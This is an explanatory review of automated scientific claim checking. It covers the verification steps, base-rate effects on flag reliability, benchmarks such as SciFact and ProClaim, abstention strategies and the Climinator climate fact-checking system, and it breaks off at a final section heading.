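# Automated checking of scientific claims: how it can help readers and editors judge misinformation, and where it fails

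## Background: what checking a scientific claim involves

Automated claim checking uses software to test factual statements against evidence. Given a claim such as "vitamin D prevents colds", a scientific claim checker searches a set of documents for relevant evidence. It then decides whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. This second step is the central task, which researchers call claim verification, and its result is called the verdict. Many recent checkers use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on a large amount of text and can read, write and answer questions.

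Interest in automated checking grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when false health claims spread quickly and some early findings turned out to be wrong. The computer scientist Lucy Lu Wang points out in an OECD essay, *Using machine learning to verify scientific claims*, that checking by hand is slow, while scientists publish millions of papers a year.

A checker may serve a reader who wants to know what to believe. It may also serve an editor or professional fact-checker, who has to decide what to publish, label or correct. The editor usually has the time and training to open the sources, but the reader often has neither.

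### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of those who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Usage varies, and one review of health research found 75 definitions of these and related terms.

The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by a US scientific advisory body, defines misinformation about science more exactly, as a statement that asserts or implies something "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The report leaves intent out of the definition because intent belongs to the person who shares a claim and is hard to establish once a post has been shared many times. This suits automated checking, because a sentence looks the same whether or not its author believed it.

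The words "at the time" matter because the evidence changes. Early in the pandemic, the consensus was that the COVID-19 virus spread through contact with surfaces, but it later shifted to airborne spread. For some months it was unclear whether hydroxychloroquine could treat the disease, until further studies showed that it was not effective. A checker that searches old documents may therefore give a verdict that was once right but is now out of date.

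The word "implies" causes a different problem, because a true claim can imply a false one. In 2022 The Washington Post ran a headline stating that vaccinated people made up a majority of COVID deaths, which was true because most of the people at highest risk had been vaccinated. Opponents of vaccination shared the headline as evidence that vaccines do not work, which is false. Software that compares the headline with the death statistics will find that they match.

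Some disputes that look factual are also partly about values. The National Academies give the example of whether breast cancer screening should start at 40 or 50. Each camp has accused the other of spreading misinformation. Yet the data can support either age, depending on how one weighs missed cancers against false positives and overdiagnosis, so finding more papers will not settle the dispute.

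### The steps, worked through on one claim

Suppose a post shows a bottle of vitamin D and reads, "Nobody tells you this, but it stops colds. Big study proved it. Take it all winter."

**Finding a claim worth checking.** The first step is to decide whether a post is worth checking, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the tasks for a yearly contest in automated fact-checking. The next step is to search for earlier fact-checks, because false claims keep returning in new wording. Wang adds that a claim must be verifiable, which rules out opinions. In the vitamin D post, "nobody tells you this" is a complaint and "take it all winter" is advice. The claim to check is "It stops colds", which people may well act on.

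**Restating the claim.** Many checkers need a claim that covers a single point and makes sense on its own. "It" has to become "vitamin D supplements". "Stops" is harder to restate because it could mean that people who take the supplements never catch colds, or only that they catch somewhat fewer. A person or model rewriting the claim can inadvertently determine the verdict by choosing one of these meanings. A reasonable version is "Taking vitamin D supplements prevents colds and similar infections."

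**Retrieving evidence.** The evidence corpus is the set of documents a checker may search, and retrieval is the search itself. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (Rashid, Baniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, which had to find which of 10,000 papers a social media post referred to. One search matched words. A second matched meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The system merged the results into 50 candidates, and an LLM scored each from 0 to 10. On 6,076 English posts, the system ranked the right paper first for 58% and in the top five for 74%. Word matching alone ranked the right paper first for 45%.

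That entry came 11th of 37 teams on the English posts. For each post, a system scores 1 point if it ranks the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth. Rashid and colleagues averaged 0.64. The winners, Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, averaged 0.76 across English, German and French posts. In their last step, an LLM reads the ten best candidates together and picks the paper that best supports the claim. This suits finding a post's source, but a checker that chose all its evidence this way would tend to judge claims to be supported, whether or not they were true.

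Real searches are also harder than the contest, in which the right paper was always in the pool. SciFact is a standard test set of biomedical claims. When researchers enlarged the corpus behind it from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000, the score for verdicts fell by at least 15 points, according to *Scientific Fact-Checking*, a survey of the field (Vladika and Matthes, 2023).

For vitamin D, a good search should find studies that pool many randomised trials. Martineau, Jolliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory tract infections*, combined 25 trials with about 11,000 participants and found a protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.88. A ratio of 1 means no difference from a placebo, and a lower ratio means fewer people with infections. A 2021 analysis found a ratio of 0.92. Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Vitamin D supplementation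 to prevent acute respiratory infections*, pooled 40 studies with 61,589 participants and found a ratio of 0.94, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.88 to 1.00. Because that range reaches 1, they reported no statistically significant protection.

**Comparing claim and evidence.** The model now reads the claim alongside the passages. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives the LLM the claim and five evidence sentences, and instructs it to use no other knowledge and to pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". If all five sentences come from the 2017 analysis, a model that follows these instructions will answer that the evidence supports the claim.

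**Giving a verdict with its source.** The 2025 analysis makes "supported" out of date. "Refuted" is fair if the claim means that vitamin D reliably stops colds, but too strong if it means a small reduction in risk, because the estimate hardly moved between 2021 and 2025 and a modest benefit remains possible. The verdict also depends on how the label is defined. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a claim as refuted even when a thorough search only fails to find support for it, which many readers would not guess from the word. Vladika and Matthes found that "not enough evidence" means in some datasets that the corpus held nothing useful, and in others that the research itself is inconclusive. These are quite different answers for someone deciding whether to buy the pills, and a link to the source and a sentence of explanation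 would show which one applies.

### Why science is harder to check than news

Checking a quotation or a vote count in a news story often comes down to finding one good record. Scientific claims seldom have one.

The first obstacle is that posts and studies use different terms. The post is about "colds", while the trials measured "acute respiratory infections", which also include pneumonia. Posts also tend to mention research vaguely. Struß and colleagues give the example "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", which names no author, year or journal. They want checkers to find the study behind such a post because direct counter-evidence to a false claim may not exist. Human fact-checkers then judge the quality of the original paper and whether the post reports it correctly.

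Studies also conflict, and some findings hold only for certain people or doses. In the 2025 vitamin D analysis, the odds ratio was 0.74 for children aged 1 to 15 and 0.70 for daily doses of 400 to 1,000 units, each statistically significant on its own. But Jolliffe and colleagues found no evidence that age or dose changes the effect, and when researchers divide trials into many subgroups, a few will look good by chance. A checker could easily miss this and use either figure to report that vitamin D works for children. Jolliffe and colleagues also found a lopsided pattern in the results, the kind that appears when small trials with disappointing outcomes go unpublished, and a checker that only compares one claim with five sentences will not detect it.

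Later work can overturn a result. In 2017 the benefit looked largest among people with a severe deficiency who took vitamin D daily or weekly, with an odds ratio of 0.30. In 2025 the odds ratio for people with that level of deficiency, across all dosing schedules, was 0.98, which means almost no effect. The two groups are not identical, but the newer result weakens the case that vitamin D helps people who lack it. Vladika and Matthes noted in 2023 that none of the datasets they surveyed took account of evidence that changes over time, conflicts, or differs in strength. A checker's high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that it would handle a case like this one well.

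### Showing evidence or ruling on truth

In Wang's view, a tool that must answer "true" or "false" will be brittle, because one result gives only limited evidence for a claim and contradictory results are common. She argues that a checker should look for both supporting and refuting evidence and show it all, without judging whether the claim is true. For the vitamin D post, such a tool would display the 2017 and 2025 analyses together, so an editor could see at once that the later one covers more than five times as many people.

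This approach can create false balance. A screen with one paper on each side would make it look like an open question whether vaccines cause autism, although the National Academies describe the research as decisively against the claim. Showing dates, study sizes and the number of studies on each side would help, but Wang says researchers still need to work out how best to communicate contradictory evidence. The checker in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", for cases where sound evidence both supports and contradicts the claim and nothing resolves the conflict. It cites both sides in those cases, but the software has to determine which questions are open.

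Wang also notes that the tools could assist fact-checkers, or educate the public and help people take part in scientific debate, and she expects these two aims to call for quite different outputs. A fact-checker can use a ranked list of passages with rough labels and discard the bad ones. A member of the public may take the label as the answer, and Wang cites an experiment in which people tended to trust a model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong. Her two-sided display seems to suit fact-checkers better, since they know how to weigh the two sides themselves.

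### Errors, and why rare falsehoods cause so many of them

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can call a true claim false, which is a false alarm, or pass a false claim as true, which is a miss. It can also abstain, which means answering that it cannot decide. Abstaining avoids some errors but leaves the person who asked without an answer.

A verification aid is anything that helps a person judge a claim, such as a label, a note, a source or a chatbot's reply. Researchers measure its effect on people using discernment, which is how much more a person believes true items than false ones. Someone who rates the accuracy of true headlines at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40 has a discernment of 30 points. If an aid lowers both ratings by 10 points, the person believes the false headlines less, but their discernment is still 30.

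How often a checker is right when it flags a post as false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common false claims are. Suppose 5% of 10,000 posts are false, and a checker is right 90% of the time on true and false posts alike. It flags 450 of the 500 false posts, but it also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 true ones. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags, about 32%, are right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same posts.

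Actual base rates vary widely. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) had professional fact-checkers judge samples of posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The share with false or misleading claims ran from 1% on LinkedIn to 25% on TikTok, and health was the topic of 42.8% of the misleading posts. Here is the same imaginary checker at several of these rates:

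| Base rate | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (LinkedIn) | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% (the example above) | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 10.6% (X) | 954 | 894 | 52% |
| 25% (TikTok) | 2,250 | 750 | 75% |

The platform figures cover only posts on contested public topics. These posts were found by keyword, and widely viewed ones were more likely to be sampled. Across all posts, including those about recipes and football, the share is probably lower and the flags would be less reliable.

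If a platform applied this checker's labels automatically at a 5% base rate, two of every three "false" labels would be on true posts. Some readers would believe the labels and doubt sound information, while others would notice the errors and learn to ignore the labels. Vladika and Matthes warn that wrong verdicts could also damage trust in human fact-checkers. For nine in ten flags to be right, with the same 450 false posts caught, the checker would have to judge about 99.5% of the 9,500 true posts correctly, wrongly flagging only about 50.

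The same tool is much more useful when an editor reviews its flags. About one in three of the 1,400 flagged posts is false, compared with one in twenty posts chosen at random, and the editor can dismiss the 950 false alarms before anyone else sees them. The 50 false posts that the tool didn't flag are still missed. Abstention can also help. Suppose the checker declines to rule on doubtful cases, and this removes 800 of the false alarms and 150 of the correct flags. Then 300 of the remaining 450 flags, or two in three, are correct, but the number of unflagged false posts rises from 50 to 200.

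## SciFact and ProClaim: checking claims against research papers

Many studies of scientific claim checking build on SciFact, a test set that Wadden, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (2020). It contains 1,409 biomedical claims and 5,183 abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. Annotators decided whether an abstract supported a claim, refuted it or gave no information about it. If it supported or refuted the claim, they also marked the sentences that showed this. Researchers can use the marked sentences to test whether a program found the right evidence as well as the right label.

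### How SciFact's claims came about

SciFact's claims started as citation sentences, in which one paper reports what another paper found. The writers, who included fifteen life-science undergraduates, turned each sentence into up to three short claims without seeing the cited abstract, so they couldn't copy its wording. The team also used the citations to find where to look for evidence.

Scientists mostly report their sources correctly, so citation sentences yield few false claims. To get more, an expert in language processing wrote negated versions of existing claims, avoiding obvious words such as "not". The team then trained a model on the claims alone to test whether their wording still revealed the correct label. Its accuracy was 44.5%, only slightly better than always predicting the most common label (41%). A model that was also given the evidence sentences reached 75.7%.

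A reversed laboratory finding is quite unlike the misinformation that people see online. Wadden and colleagues wrote that they wanted to help researchers make sense of findings, not to counter disinformation.

The SciFact paper's program fetched three abstracts per claim by matching words, picked out likely evidence sentences and labelled each abstract. Some of its errors came from missing background knowledge, such as the fact that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly. Others came from faulty reasoning about cause and effect. For example, if removing a protein slows a tumour, the protein helps the tumour grow, but the program could conclude the opposite.

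The team also tried the program on COVID-19. A medical student wrote 36 claims, the program searched a collection of coronavirus papers for evidence, and an annotator judged its output plausible for 23 claims (64%). Output counted as plausible if at least half of the abstracts found for a claim had a reasonable label and reasonable evidence sentences, which is a fairly low bar. For a claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had shown good results against coronavirus, the program returned evidence for and against. Lucy Lu Wang, one of SciFact's creators, argues for showing readers both sides in this way.

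### A corpus a hundred times larger

Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, tested systems on the larger corpus of 500,000 abstracts, using 279 of SciFact's claims. The best systems of the time lost 16 to 32 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much of the evidence a system finds with how much of what it reports is correct.

The systems failed in different ways. VerT5erini, which was not trained on irrelevant abstracts, still found about two thirds of the evidence, but only 25% of what it reported was correct, down from 64%. An editor using it would have to discard many useless papers. MultiVerS was trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one. About 74% of what it reported was correct, as before, but it found only 41% of the evidence, down from 71%, so an editor using it might never see a paper that changes the verdict.

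These scores are approximate because nobody could read 500,000 abstracts for every claim. Experts read the 732 claim-abstract pairs that the systems were most confident about, and the team assumed that the other new pairs contained no evidence.

The larger corpus also contains more conflicting evidence. In SciFact-Open, 16 of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts have both supporting and refuting evidence, whereas no claim in SciFact does. Many of these conflicts arise because the claim and the evidence differ in scope. For example, most of the abstracts about one claim refute the idea that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one suggests that drinking may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators checked 206 pairs of claims and evidence for differences in scope and found them in 44%.

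### From one paper to the consensus of a field

SciFact and SciFact-Open score a system on one claim and one abstract at a time, but judging whether a claim is true requires knowing what the literature as a whole shows. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (October 2026) treats checking a claim against the literature as a separate task. No single paper is enough to answer the question, so a system has to choose which papers to read and judge when it has read enough. The researchers built a system called ProClaim to do this, and a dataset to test it.

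The dataset has 718 claims from five databases that specialists curate. Of these, 531 concern molecular biology, 102 planets outside the solar system, and 85 nuclear physics. The labels follow the specialists' decisions. For example, a claim that an object is a planet counts as supported if astronomers have confirmed it, and as refuted if they reported it as a planet and later ruled it out. In all, 403 claims are labelled "support" and 315 "refute".

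The claims are tidier than those on social media. Each follows one of five sentence patterns. For example, curators reject the claim "CSK directly activates SRC", which is about two proteins. The dataset contains no claims that scientists have yet to settle, so a system never gets credit for abstaining.

A first experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, on 406 of the protein claims. The model's verdict matched the label 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had chosen as the reference for the claim, and 52.2% of the time when it instead read five abstracts from an ordinary search. Always answering "support" would have scored 54.7%.

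### How ProClaim decides when to stop

ProClaim works in rounds:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a search query and retrieves papers from PubMed and Semantic Scholar, two indexes of research literature. For physics and astronomy it uses only Semantic Scholar.
2. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracts the facts that bear on the claim, from the full text where it is available. It labels each fact as supporting, refuting or neutral, and records which paper it came from.
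3. A separate program, called the judge, gives the collected record a score from 0 to 1 for whether it is sufficient.
4. If the score reaches 0.8, or after four rounds, Sonnet 4.6 gives a verdict. Otherwise it looks for gaps in the record and searches again.

The record of facts seems to help. In a sample of 200 claims, Sonnet 4.6 matched the label for 77% when it read the facts extracted from the papers, 70% when it read the full texts of the same papers where available, and 65% when it read their abstracts. An editor can also check a list of facts with their sources.

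The judge is a small neural network that the researchers trained on SciFact-Open. It takes into account, among other things, how closely the papers match the claim, how recent they are and whether they agree. ProClaim reached 77% on the sample with this judge, compared with 65% when the researchers made it always use all four rounds. But they trained the judge to reward consistent evidence, so several weak studies that agree could end the search too early.

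### Results by field

The researchers compared ProClaim with several other systems, including the general-purpose agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). These had the same paper search tools and also ran on Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the share of claims for which each system's verdict matched the label, with the share on which it abstained in brackets.

| Field and number of claims | Share labelled "support" | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
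|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins (101) | 38% | 80% (12%) | 83% (4%) | 86% (4%) |
| Contact between cells (305) | 60% | 78% (5%) | 74% (5%) | 74% (3%) |
| Gene regulation (125) | 39% | 72% (14%) | 82% (10%) | 79% (10%) |
| Planets (102) | 54% | 66% (14%) | 55% (33%) | 57% (28%) |
| Nuclear physics (85) | 91% | 52% (36%) | 22% (65%) | 19% (59%) |

ProClaim matched the label on 73% of the 718 claims, and the two general agents matched it on 68% each. The general agents did better on protein signals and gene regulation, but ProClaim beat them in the other three fields. FIRE, a web-search checker that the team adapted to search papers, scored 70% on planets, higher than ProClaim.

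Its lead in nuclear physics is less impressive than it looks, because 91% of those claims are labelled "support". A program that always answered "support" would easily have beaten every system in the table.

The matching rate also doesn't distinguish wrong verdicts from abstentions. On claims about planets, ProClaim was right more often than Claude Code, but it also gave a wrong verdict on about 20% of claims, against 12% for Claude Code, which abstained more. A newspaper that is especially worried about publishing a false correction might reasonably prefer Claude Code for these claims.

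ProClaim also uses a lot of computation. On the claims about contact between cells, its main model processed about 612,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per claim, and Claude Code processed 134,000. That may be acceptable for someone maintaining a database, but probably not for a platform checking thousands of posts.

The team switched off Sonnet 4.6's step-by-step reasoning mode to compare all the systems on similar terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. The percentages are therefore better evidence about ProClaim's design than about what the best checker could do in December 2026.

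### When missing support counts as refutation

In the experiment with one or five abstracts, the model answered "refute" too often because it treated a lack of clear support for the claim as evidence against it.

The instructions partly explain the error, since every system used the study's broad definition of "refuted", which includes claims that a thorough search fails to support. But reading five abstracts isn't a thorough search, because an abstract may omit a result reported in the paper's tables, and the right paper may not be among the five.

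The rule suits a database curator, who needs supporting evidence to keep an entry. For the public, "we found no support in five abstracts" would be more accurate than "refuted".

Searching for longer appears to reduce the problem. In one version of ProClaim, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, decided when to stop searching. On the 101 claims about protein signals, this version was right in 98% of its "refute" verdicts but only 74% of its "support" verdicts. Its remaining errors were mostly misses.

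Sonnet 4.6 can also err towards support under different instructions. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) asked it to judge claims from a single abstract and to answer "not enough information" if the abstract did not settle them. When that was the correct answer, the model chose "supports" 34% of the time and "contradicts" about 10% of the time. The two studies used different claims, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that how a label is defined can change which mistakes a model makes.

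A model that is allowed to abstain may still give a verdict when it has no relevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested this on general news claims by removing all the relevant evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. The checkers still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because a model can remember facts from its training.

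Larger models in the same study were more cautious. With the evidence restored, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, while one from the same family with 27 billion judged only 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

### Abstaining unless two models agree

A checker can be more careful by accepting a verdict only when two different models reach it independently. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested this on 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. It paired an LLM with a smaller model that judges whether a single sentence supports or contradicts a claim. If the two disagreed, the system answered "not enough evidence".

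When the models agreed on a verdict, it was right 91% of the time with the LLM Qwen3 8B, 89% with Llama 3.1 8B and 78% with Mistral 7B. But the models agreed on only 31% to 38% of the claims, and the overall score fell for all three LLMs. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones.

The smaller model was poorly suited to checking the LLM's verdicts. It labelled 697 of the CliniFact claims "contradict", although none of them has that label, so many of the disagreements were not evidence that the LLM was wrong. Requiring the two models to agree raised the share of "support" verdicts that were correct from 75% to 82% for Mistral, the weakest LLM. For Qwen3, that share stayed at 94%, while the share of supported claims that the system recognised fell from 63% to 49%. Requiring agreement therefore seems most useful when the main model is weak.

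The scoring also made the rule look worse. All the SciFact claims in this test were either supported or contradicted, so every "not enough evidence" answer counted as an error, even if the system was only declining to guess. An editor would want the system to distinguish between a lack of evidence and its own uncertainty about how to judge the claim.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a confidence score instead of a second opinion to decide whether to judge a claim. The system splits the claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and a small model compares each condition with the evidence. Confidence is high when, for at least one essential condition, the strongest support is much stronger or much weaker than the strongest contradiction. The system abstains when confidence is below a chosen threshold.

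Across six LLMs, abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced the error rate among the remaining answers, while the choice of LLM affected accuracy only modestly. An operator can also adjust the confidence threshold, which isn't possible when the test is whether two models agree. But Abdaljalil and colleagues treat abstention as having no downside, although an editor may then have to check the claim by hand.

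### Opening the full text when the abstract is not enough

A checker can read more of the paper instead of abstaining. The DeepSciVerify system first gives the claim and the abstract to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 returns "supports" or "contradicts", that verdict is final. If it returns "not enough information", the system looks for the full paper, selects up to two long passages that best match the claim and passes them to OpenAI's older GPT-4.

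Sadeghi and colleagues chose the models based on the errors they make. GPT-5.4 is cautious, answering "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. This would be a weakness if the model worked alone, but here that answer only sends the claim on for a closer look. GPT-4 made more balanced errors, so the team used it for the final decision.

The system decided 67% of claims from the abstract alone. It scored 86.7 out of 100, while GPT-4, the best single model reading only abstracts, scored 82.2. The test had only 91 claims, so the gain is about four more correct answers. The team could obtain the full text for 81% of the papers cited across the whole dataset, so some claims could be checked only against the abstract.

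The system also cannot detect when an abstract overstates the paper's results, because it does not check the full text once the abstract appears to support a claim.

Supplying more text does not always help. GPT-4 scored slightly lower, at 81.3, in the team's simpler comparison using the full text. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by surrounding the evidence for a claim with unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and was lowest when the evidence sat in the middle. This fits with ProClaim's finding that a short list of extracted facts works better than whole papers. However, the tests used five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and newer models may cope better.

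### Claims that are only partly supported

Many claims go a little further than their evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had LLMs support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations rarely contradicted the claims or were entirely irrelevant, but they often supported only part of a claim. In one type of failure, which the study calls "unsupported addition", the quotation fully supports some of the statements in a claim but not the rest. A reader who sees a real quotation beside the claim could easily miss the unsupported statements.

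Some checkers have a verdict for such cases. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks whether the references in a scientific manuscript support its claims, uses "partially supported" for minor overstatements, missing nuances and shifts in scope. SciFact-Open's annotators went further and rewrote claims to fit the evidence. One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the study behind it covered only women with gynaecological cancer, so the annotators narrowed the claim to that kind of care. An editor can use a corrected claim straight away instead of having to find the problem behind a "partially supported" label.

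Errors in the less prominent part of a claim are the hardest to catch. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure more in men than in women, the claim "the drug lowers blood pressure, especially in women" would have a true main point and a false detail. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built about 200 claims of this general kind for each of clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, and compared them with ordinary false claims, whose main point is wrong.

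All eight commercial models tested rejected a smaller share of the partly true claims than of the ordinary false ones. On trial reports, GPT-5.4 rejected 94% of the ordinary false claims and 89% of the partly true ones. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% and 74% on trial reports, and 87% and 61% on charts. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent advantage came from rejecting claims of every kind, since it accepted only 56% of the true claims about charts.

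The models seem to struggle with combining facts. When Liu and colleagues gave them the relevant facts one by one, accuracy did not consistently improve, but it did improve when they also explained how the facts fitted together. When told to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, Gemini caught more of the false details but also rejected more true claims.

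## Climinator: checking climate claims with several models

The Climinator system checks claims about climate change. Several language models judge the same claim using different sources, and another model compares their answers and writes the conclusion. *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) presented the system in the journal npj Climate Action. An earlier preprint, *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2024), described its tests. The figures below come from the preprint and may differ from those in the published version. In the preprint, every part of the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

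### The advocates and the mediator

If a claim makes several points, a model first splits it into parts. Models that the team calls advocates then judge it, each from its own sources:

- The first uses the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.
- The second uses five reports from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency.
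- The third uses about 290,000 abstracts of papers on climate change from 2015 to 2022.
- The fourth uses about 190,000 abstracts by 1,000 climate scientists whom the news agency Reuters ranked as the most influential.
- A fifth, GPT-4 with no documents, relies on general knowledge. It takes part only in a variant called Climinator+.

Each advocate outputs its reasoning, a description of how strong and consistent the evidence is, and either a verdict or "not enough information". The possible verdicts come from Climate Feedback, a website where climate scientists rate media claims on a twelve-label scale from "correct" to "incorrect".

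The mediator then reads all the answers. Its instructions tell it not to settle disagreements by majority vote and to ignore advocates that lack information. If advocates reach opposite conclusions from different evidence, the mediator sends them follow-up questions. The advocates see each other's replies and may change their verdicts.

### One claim about the Amazon

In October 2020 The Guardian reported that the Amazon was "near tipping point of switching from rainforest to savannah". The IPCC advocate listed fourteen findings on this claim. According to these findings, deforestation, fire and warming raise the risk of such a shift, but its timing is hard to predict, and in most simulations the forest does not die back. The advocate rated the claim "mostly accurate".

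The WMO advocate found evidence that the region is getting drier but nothing about a tipping point, so it answered "not enough information". Both advocates that used abstracts rated the claim "mostly accurate". One of them cited a study that puts the tipping point at 4°C of warming or the loss of 40% of the forest.

The mediator found that the WMO reports did not contradict the claim and disregarded the answer based on them. It rated the claim "mostly accurate", with some uncertainty about timing, and generated no follow-up questions.

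Climate Feedback had rated the claim "imprecise". The study behind the article examined how resilient the forest is and where the climate would allow savannah, and it did not show that a switch was imminent. None of Climinator's advocates cited that study. Climinator judged whether research in general supports the claim, while Climate Feedback judged whether the article reported its source correctly. The two also differed over the word "near", which the IPCC advocate's evidence did little to support.

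Climate Feedback had assessed a longer version of the claim, which gave the share of the forest at risk as 40%. When the team entered that version, Climinator reported that the evidence did not fully support the 40% figure, but its overall verdict stayed the same. Leippold and colleagues argue that Climinator's accuracy score is too low, because the study's lead author had told Climate Feedback that the statement did not in itself misrepresent the work. An editor would probably find Climinator's comment on the 40% figure more useful than either verdict.

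### How well the verdicts matched human ratings

The main test used 170 claims that Climate Feedback had already rated. The team merged the site's twelve labels into seven, then five, then two. With seven labels, Climinator matched the scientists on 63% of the claims and GPT-4 alone on 49%. With only "correct" and "incorrect", the figures were 97% and 94%. The published scores imply these counts for the two-label test:

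| System | Right | True claims called false | False claims passed as true | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climinator | 165 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 160 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| IPCC advocate alone | 156 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Always answering "incorrect" | 156 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Only 14 of the 170 claims were true, so a program that called everything false would have scored 92%. In this version of the test, Climinator's clearest advantage over GPT-4 was that it raised fewer false alarms, but the difference was three claims and could easily be chance. The seven-label result is better evidence that the documents help.

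Climinator raised two false alarms. One was on a claim that temperatures near the South Pole had risen three times faster than the global average. Climinator labelled it "unsupported", which counts as "incorrect" in the two-label scheme. The other was on a claim that seas could rise six or seven feet by 2100. The advocates' instructions include a warning about extreme scenarios, which may explain the verdict, although the claim was only that such a rise was possible.

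The misses were the Amazon claim, a claim that the Earth has been cooling for 4,000 years, and a claim that scientists and policy-makers agree that two degrees of warming is a point of no return.

The preprint's list of the 170 claims also includes ten claims twice. Climinator rated one of these, the claim about 4,000 years of cooling, "mostly accurate" in one place and "inaccurate" in the other. An editor who checked the claim only once would not see that the verdict could change.

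A second test used 163 claims from Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, such as "We're heading into an ice age". The site doesn't label its claims, so GPT-4 assigned labels based on the site's explanations. Climinator's verdicts matched 161 of these labels (99%). GPT-4 without documents matched only 84%, mainly because it gave no verdict on 19 claims.

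This result is weaker than it looks. Only five of the claims had a label that counted as "correct", so always answering "incorrect" would have scored 97%. GPT-4 also produced both the labels and Climinator's verdicts, so the test would count a verdict as a success if GPT-4 misunderstood the claim in the same way both times.

The mediator asked no follow-up questions in either test, so the gains came from the documents and from combining several sets of them. The tests therefore don't show whether debate helps. Combining sources mostly filled gaps. For example, the WMO advocate could not decide on a quarter of the Climate Feedback claims, but other advocates could. Adding GPT-4's general knowledge as a fifth advocate did not improve accuracy.

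### Adding an advocate for climate denial

To provoke a debate, the team added an advocate instructed to argue as a climate change denier. Its sources were two reports by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), published by the Heartland Institute, a US organisation that promotes climate denial. The team also made the mediator's instructions neutral by removing the descriptions of the mediator as a climate scientist and of all the documents as trustworthy.

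On its own, the new advocate matched Climate Feedback on 31% of the 170 claims. The team then tried it in two groups:

- **Against all four document-based advocates.** The mediator asked follow-up questions on 25 claims. After the second round, 95% of the verdicts were right.
- **Against the IPCC advocate alone.** The mediator asked follow-up questions on 64 claims. Accuracy was 58% after the first round, when undecided claims counted as errors, and again 95% after the second.

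Climinator made eight errors in each group, compared with five without the denier, so a single dissenting advocate did not make the system much less accurate. The second group's result is more interesting because the IPCC advocate could not win by majority.

The experiment cannot show whether the mediator weighed the evidence or simply deferred to the IPCC. Always siding with the IPCC would also have scored well, since nearly all the claims were false and most contradicted mainstream science. A fairer test would include claims on which the dissenter is right. The neutral instructions also could not remove what GPT-4 had learned about climate science in training.

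The denier may also have been a weak opponent. When the team gave it 81 claims from the summary of one of the NIPCC's own reports, it rated none of them "correct" and answered "not enough information" on 58. Leippold and colleagues say this shows how unsound climate scepticism is, but poor retrieval is at least as likely an explanation, because the report was in the denier's own collection. The team also didn't test an opponent that cites real studies selectively or invents some, as a skilled human would.

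The debate did help with claims that mix true and false statements. In one claim, the NIPCC said that droughts have not become more frequent or intense, and that rising carbon dioxide helps plants use water efficiently. After two rounds, Climinator rated the first part "incorrect" and the second "mostly accurate".

### Whether the models already knew the answers

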